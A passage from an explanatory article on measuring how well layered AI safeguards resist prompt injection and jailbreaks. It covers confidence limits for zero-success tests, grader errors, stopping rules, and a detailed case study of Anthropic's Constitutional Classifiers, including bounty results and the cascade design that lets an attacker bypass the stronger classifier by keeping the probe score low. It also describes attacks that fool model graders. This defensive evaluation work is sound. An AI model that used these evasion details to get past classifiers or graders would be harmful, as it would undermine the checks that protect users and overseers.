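That agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now well behind the frontier. Language models now write prompt injections too, as in the automated search by Ma and colleagues. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) is about using many agents at once, but it still lists human testers among the sources of effective injections against leading models.

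A failed attack by last year's agent is weak evidence about this year's attackers, even if the pipeline hasn't changed. An evaluator who uses an agent should therefore record which model it ran on and when.

### What zero successes can rule out

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their seven-stage pipeline on Llama-2 300 times, and no attack succeeded. The 3/n rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true success rate at 1%. The exact limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which n independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time:

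p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The rule of thumb also gives about 1.0% for 300 attempts, but it is slightly too high for small tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed report their result as no successful attack found within the stated budget, "not as a measured zero".

Even the 1% upper limit is optimistic, because the 300 attempts were three runs on the same 100 requests. If each request gave the same result every time, there would be only 100 independent trials and the limit would be 3.0%. The proper limit is between 1% and 3.0%.

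The result is also little evidence that most of the stages help. About 44 of 300 attempts succeeded against undefended Llama-2, and adding the guard classifier alone reduced that to about four. The other six stages therefore had only about four successful attacks left to prevent.

The office assistant's specification has 40 goals. If the testers achieve none of them, the upper limit on the success rate is 7.2%, or 13.9% for the 20 refund goals alone. To get the limit below 1%, the company would need to test at least 299 goals with no successes. It can't treat the 20,000 e-mails as 20,000 trials, because each e-mail in a search builds on earlier ones and whatever blocks one attempt at a goal may block them all.

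These limits apply only to goals like the ones tested and to attackers who search in the same way. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who deliberately looks for that input may find it quickly.

### Running the search again

Automated searches involve chance, so a second run can succeed where the first failed. This is the main reason the repeat searches on undefended Vicuna, which differed only in their random numbers, had a correlation of only 0.62. The runs agreed on about 85% of requests, which is higher than the correlation because both runs succeeded on most of the easy ones.

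The correlation φ and the success rate p together give a more useful figure:

chance that a second run succeeds where the first failed = p(1 − φ)

For Vicuna, a second identical search would succeed on about 28% (0.74 × 0.38) of the requests where the first failed. For Llama-2, where the success rate was 15% and the average correlation 0.30, it would succeed on about 10%. Counting a request as broken if either of two runs succeeded would raise Llama-2's rate from 15% to about 23%.

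Two runs are too few to measure this variation. On Llama-2, the correlations between the three pairs of runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the 0.50, and their conclusion about the defenses seemed clear, but the third run overturned it. Testers also need to check that their runs are independent. In an earlier version of the study, searches against different defenses used the same random numbers, so they could repeat one another.

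Most of the variation came from the search, but some came from the model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed resent 700 finished prompts, 6.3% of the responses differed, even though the model always chose the most probable next token. Small differences in how the computer grouped the calculations had changed which of two nearly tied tokens ranked higher. The company's testers should therefore resend e-mails that nearly worked.

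Repeating one search can't make up for the kinds of attack it misses. Of 300 attempts against the guard classifier on Vicuna, the genetic search succeeded in nine and the rewriting attack in 58, with only three in common. At least one of the two methods succeeded in 64 of the 300, or 21%, which is seven times the genetic search's own rate.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader that misses successful attacks makes a pipeline look stronger than it is. A model trained to avoid harmful text may miss them by refusing to grade it. In the main attack by Alotaibi and Ahmed, counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have hidden 7 to 9 percentage points of attack success for most configurations. Undefended Vicuna's measured rate, for example, would have fallen from 74% to 66%. A larger test wouldn't correct this error, because the grader refuses most often when an attack has worked.

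Graders' verdicts also vary, both between graders and when one grader repeats a request. The same grader gave different verdicts on 4.7% of pairs of identical requests, so Alotaibi and Ahmed asked it five times and used the majority verdict. In three runs, the grader agreed with one from another developer on 78% to 87% of responses.

One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the verdicts, mostly cases where the grader had given inconsistent verdicts or refused to give one. The researcher counted 494 successful attacks, and the automated graders counted 402. The graders also counted 69% of the attacks that the researcher considered successful. One person's labels are an imperfect standard, and the 69% would probably be higher on easier cases. Using the researcher's labels raised each configuration's success rate by at most six percentage points.

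A null result is also weaker if the grader misses some successful attacks. If the grader recognizes a share s of them, the upper limit on the attack's success rate after zero recorded successes in n independent trials is about 3/(s × n). With 300 trials and s = 0.69, the limit is about 1.4%, compared with 1.0% for a grader that misses none.

Attacks can fool the grader in either direction. A search exploits whatever raises its score, including the grader's mistakes. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, the goal was to make the model produce a certain phrase, and the attacker model found that repeating the phrase many times raised the score. The high scores were therefore weak evidence about the defense. Checking successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, removes such errors.

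It doesn't catch working attacks that the grader recorded as failures. This error is a particular risk when the grader is a language model, because text that gets a harmful reply past an output classifier may also cause the grader to mark the reply as harmless. The company would then count a successful attack as evidence that the pipeline is strong.

Model graders can be very easy to influence. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, took deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation and tried 15 ways of manipulating the models that graded them. The strongest combined several fixed tricks and raised the score in about 95% of translation cases, counting any increase, however small. When the grader had to choose between the poor answer and a good one, it failed to choose the good one 51% of the time. The defense that worked best against these attacks also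 badly distorted the grading of ordinary answers. These graders were judging quality, not harm, so the figures are a reason for caution about model graders in general but can't be used to correct the results of a jailbreak test.

The office assistant is easier to grade than a chatbot because a script can check whether money left the account. But scripts make mistakes. Nasr and colleagues found errors in AgentDojo's automatic scoring and had people decide participants' appeals. The company should have someone read a random sample of the failures and all of the near misses. Any model used for grading should play no part in the search, a rule Alotaibi and Ahmed followed.

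### A stopping rule

Testing can't continue forever, and testers who decide as they go may stop when they like the result. The company should write its stopping rule into the specification. For a favourable result, it could require all of the following:

1. The attack has passed the four tests in the table above.
2. The last doubling of the budget achieved no new goals.
3. Fresh runs of the main search, and a search of a different kind, achieved no new goals.
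4. People who know the whole design have tried every goal that the automated searches missed.
5. A reader has checked a sample of the failures and found no hidden successes.

The 500 e-mails per goal could cover two runs of the main search and one of a different search, at 150 e-mails each, leaving 50 for human attackers. Tests on weakened copies don't count toward the 500. If the time or money runs out before the company has met all five conditions, it should report the test as unfinished. A small company may reasonably accept that and make a narrower claim.

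An unfavourable result takes much less work to establish. One confirmed refund that breaks the written policy disproves a claim that the assistant never pays such refunds. Testers can stop once the attacks have achieved more goals than the company will accept, because more searching can only add to that number.

If the testers achieve none of the goals and meet all five conditions, the strongest statement the company can make is something like this (the figures are invented):

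"In November 2026, two specialists and three automated searches attacked the pipeline with full knowledge of its design and 500 e-mails per goal. They achieved none of the 40 goals. The same team achieved 34 of the 40 against the undefended model and found 9 of 10 planted weaknesses. The pipeline refused 31 of 2,000 legitimate e-mails."

The company could add that, for similar goals and the same attackers, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%. The company couldn't claim that the assistant is secure or that 93% of attacks will fail. The result also applies only to the versions tested, so the company would need to run the attack again after replacing the model or retraining a filter.

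## Judging a published evaluation: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Few published evaluations come with a claim that narrow, so readers usually have to work out for themselves what a result supports. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good case to practise on because they protect a commercial model and the company has published a lot about how people attacked them, including unfavourable results.

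The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main target is the universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that a novice needs reliable help at many steps of a long scientific process, so a universal jailbreak is much more dangerous than one that works on a single question.

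### The first system

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about allowed and forbidden content. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the first system, the input classifier reads only the prompt and the output classifier reads only the reply. The output classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

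Anthropic tested two versions in different ways, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Main test | 183 active human attackers | About 10,000 machine-generated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than with no classifiers |
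| Added compute | High, with no figure published | 23.7% |

The thousands of hours of human testing and the 0.38% refusal figure therefore come from tests of different systems. The machine-generated set was fixed, although it included attacks designed to get past classifiers. The refusal figure is an increase of about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

### The successor and its cascade

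Further testing revealed attacks in which the prompt and the reply each looked innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the two classifiers that read the prompt and the reply separately.

To reduce that, they built a cascade, in which a cheap first stage screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a costlier classifier. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first passes on a share e, then

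average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In the first cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and e was about 10%, so the average compute per exchange was 0.43 × c₂. The final production system's first stage is a linear probe, which uses internal activity that the guarded model has to compute anyway, so c₁ is almost zero. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, so the average falls to about 0.055 × c₂, an eighth of the earlier figure. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% extra compute on traffic to Claude Opus 4.

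A cascade also changes the attacker's task. In the pipeline formula at the start, any stage could refuse by itself. The production system refuses only if

z_probe > s and 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier > t

where z is each stage's raw score and s and t are thresholds. An attacker has to defeat only one of these conditions. If the probe's score stays below s, the stronger classifier never reads the exchange, so the second stage can prevent false refusals but can't catch anything the probe misses. The developer can set s low to compensate, because passing an exchange on doesn't refuse anyone.

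On about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers, the errors of the probe and a separate classifier were less alike than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, which biases it upward. The bias is probably small, because equal weights did almost as well.

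### Who attacked, and what they found

To test the prototype, Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people and counted 183 as active. Most of those invited had attacked language models before. Participants received a description of the architecture and ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. For most of the program, they could submit a set of answers, learn which ones had passed, and try once more. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points on a grading rubric as an unguarded model's answer typically did.

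Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' own accounts of their effort, which may be too high. None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions. Across all their reports, the best participant answered six questions in as much detail as the unguarded model.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an evaluation of the whole pipeline should count it, since an attacker would have received the text.

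Anthropic then opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the company's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day demonstration would have recorded no complete success. Four people passed all eight in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

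For the second paper, Cunningham and colleagues ran similar programs against four designs. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the guarded model to answer at least six of eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight in half the detail | Compute for safeguards | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
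| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | Not reported | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

For the first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no attack got answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's. This standard is harder for an attacker to meet than the one used in the other rows, so the cascade may have had universal jailbreaks by that looser standard.

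Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, for a maximum reward of $35,000. Its low rate of vulnerabilities is encouraging but is based on only one discovered vulnerability. If its rate had been the same as for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The guarded models also differed, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions over the course of the programs. The changes don't obviously favour the newer designs, because some should have helped the attackers, who received sample questions and rubrics in the last two programs.

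### The tests against the requirements

The table compares the prototype's bounty program and the production system's with what a pipeline-aware test needs.

| Requirement | Prototype, 2025 | Production system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The tested version is practical to deploy | Not met: it refused 44% of traffic | Met: it refused 0.05% |
| Attackers know the design | Partly met: they had a description of the architecture | Not reported for the new cascade |
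| Attackers get a useful search signal | Partly met: one round of grades, with no mention of classifier scores | Partly met: sample questions and rubrics, with no mention of classifier scores |
| Attacks adapt to the whole pipeline | Partly met: people adapted, but there was no systematic automated search | Partly met, for the same reason |
| The report states the budget | Met | Met |
| The same effort goes into attacking the undefended model | Not met: only a replay of old prompts | Not reported |
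| New attacks measure what each stage adds | Not met: only a replay of old prompts | Partly met: new attacks on each design, but with different models and questions |
| People check the grader | Partly met: they reviewed high-scoring answers | Not reported |
| The success rate comes with a margin of error | Not reported | Not reported |

The replay took a sample of the attack prompts used against the prototype and ran them on versions of the system with different defenses. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. These figures don't show how well each version would resist attacks written for it. Participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get past the classifiers, which is probably why so few prompts worked even on the unprotected model.

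The grader was another weak point because it gave high scores to many answers that were long or only loosely related to the question but mentioned the right terms. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers had mainly exploited the grading. These grading errors make the prototype look weaker than it was, so correcting them would favour Anthropic. In the public demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes.

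The refusal rates are averages over all traffic, and few people ask about pathogens or toxins. If 1% of queries concerned biology and every refusal fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of biology queries. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Can a bounty program overestimate security?

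McKenzie and colleagues think the prototype's test may show how well it resists attacks of low or medium sophistication, but warn that a time-limited exercise "could severely overestimate system security". They found their staged attack, STACK, through the kind of systematic search that the bounty lacked.

Many participants in the first program, which tested the prototype, may have stopped too early. Its 183 active attackers spent an average of about 26 hours each. In the later program against separate classifiers, the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find, by their finders' own estimates.

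The first cascade provides more direct evidence. No bounty participant found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in full detail, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

Government testers had better access than the bounty participants. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart received unprotected models, architecture documents, lists of known vulnerabilities and live classifier scores. They found universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the defense instead of just patching it. These conditions are close to those of a pipeline-aware test, but Anthropic published no hours, attempt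 counts or success rates for this testing.

Anthropic still has a reasonable case for running bounty programs. Bounty participants learned which answers had passed, an advantage over a real novice, who would have to try the instructions to find out. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to them. A large public program also brings in a wider variety of attacks than a small expert team would. These are good reasons to run both kinds of test, but a bounty program doesn't replace an informed automated search.

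Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because an attack that answers only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues in effect reply with a simple model. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But an attacker can retry the failed steps, combine several attacks or look up some answers elsewhere. The later count of high-risk vulnerabilities partly addresses Willison's objection, because an attack needs only six of the eight answers to be counted.

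### How much ability survives an attack

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports evasion rates of 92% to 100% for an automated attack on a deployed classifier. These rates count every exchange the classifier failed to block, regardless of the quality of the answer. The paper mainly examines how much of its ability a model keeps under attack.

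Some attacks make a model much worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of these on Claude Opus 4 with hard multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance. Both attacks would count as successes in a test that only checks whether the model refused, although the answers might be of little use.

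Zhu and colleagues applied 28 attacks to five Claude models on five sets of harmless biology questions. They asked each question in ten ways and, for each attack and question set, kept the score from the way that worked best, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Losses tended to be greater on questions that require more reasoning. In an early experiment with a longer agent task, the average loss was 40%.

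An evaluator should therefore grade the content of each answer, and repeat the grading whenever the guarded model changes. An attack that gets past the same classifier before and after a model upgrade can produce a useful answer only after it. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to base safety arguments on the assumption that attacks weaken the model. Their evidence covers one company's models, and most of the 28 attacks do not get past current classifiers. The researchers also assume that if an attack weakens the model's performance on harmless questions, it does so on harmful ones too.

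### What a deployer can claim

From the January 2026 paper, Anthropic could fairly claim that paid attackers, in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, found one way to get at least six of eight weapons questions answered in half the detail of an unguarded model, and no way to get all eight. It could also claim that the system refused 0.05% of a month's traffic, but not that no universal jailbreak exists. The May 2026 result gives strong reason to expect that an automated search can do better than the bounty participants, although the May test measured evasion of a classifier and did not repeat the January test.

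A company that builds on Claude can repeat that claim only for the same model, classifiers and subject. The office assistant's owner would learn nothing from it about stopping fraudulent refund requests, because those requests don't mention weapons.

### What monitoring and rapid response add

All these tests measured whether an attack could get answers past the classifiers. The operator of a deployed system can also monitor accounts over time. Finding a new attack usually takes many blocked attempts, which make an account stand out even if each attempt looks minor. Anthropic also runs slower classifiers after the fact and works with threat-intelligence partners to find universal jailbreaks already in use. It left the classifiers unchanged during the public demonstration, so the result doesn't include any benefit from fixing weaknesses as they appear.

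Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could measure these benefits. Banning testers would waste their time, so the main test only tells them when they would have lost an account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new one, and the developer adds that time to the testers' results. If a harmful project needs r answers, and a novice could use Q answers a day from an unguarded model, then

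total time = r/Q + E(r)

where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards. With invented figures, 60 answers at two a day take 30 days. If evasion takes 50 days and four bans cost five days each, the project takes 100 days. The developer then estimates how many people would persist that long, and how much harm they would do.

Bans slow down people developing an attack much more than people who buy a finished one and need only a few queries. Against finished attacks, the AI developer relies on noticing and fixing the weakness in time. Clymer and colleagues set a deadline of one month, which is short enough in their simulation because risk takes three months to reach an unacceptable level after a universal jailbreak appears. They call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say their approach doesn't yet cover harms that take only a few requests.

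The office assistant has that problem. Banned senders can change address, and a refund may go out before anyone reads an alert, so the monthly limits in the permission check matter more. A company that relies on monitoring should test it by planting attack accounts and recording how many it catches, how soon, and how many honest customers it suspends.

### A checklist for any such report

1. **Version.** Did the testers attack the version that customers use, with the same thresholds and software around it?
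2. **Scope.** Which harms and languages did the test cover, and did it include actions as well as text?
3. **False refusals.** Does the rate come from the tested version, and from legitimate requests close to the forbidden subject?
4. **Knowledge.** Did the attackers know every stage and how the stages fit together?
5. **Feedback.** After a failure, could they see scores, or at least which stage had blocked them?
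6. **Adaptation.** Did they build attacks for the whole pipeline and revise them after failures?
7. **Variety.** Did both skilled people and automated searches take part?
8. **Budget.** How many attempts and hours went into each goal, and was the success rate still rising at the end?
9. **Success.** Did the definition stay the same throughout, and does the report include partial successes?
10. **Grading.** Did people check a sample of both successes and failures, including any the grader refused to judge?
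11. **Controls.** Did the same effort beat the undefended model and find weaknesses planted on purpose?
12. **Uncertainty.** How many separate goals were there, and how high a success rate is still compatible with the result?
13. **Stages.** If the report credits one stage, did anyone write new attacks for the pipeline without it?
14. **Exclusions.** Which successful attacks did the developer leave out, and would a real attacker have benefited from them?
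15. **Outside results.** Have independent testers broken this version or a close relative, perhaps in a footnote or a later paper?
16. **Response.** If the safety claim depends on bans or quick fixes, has anyone measured how fast they work?
17. **Age.** Have the model, the filters or the available attacks changed since the test?
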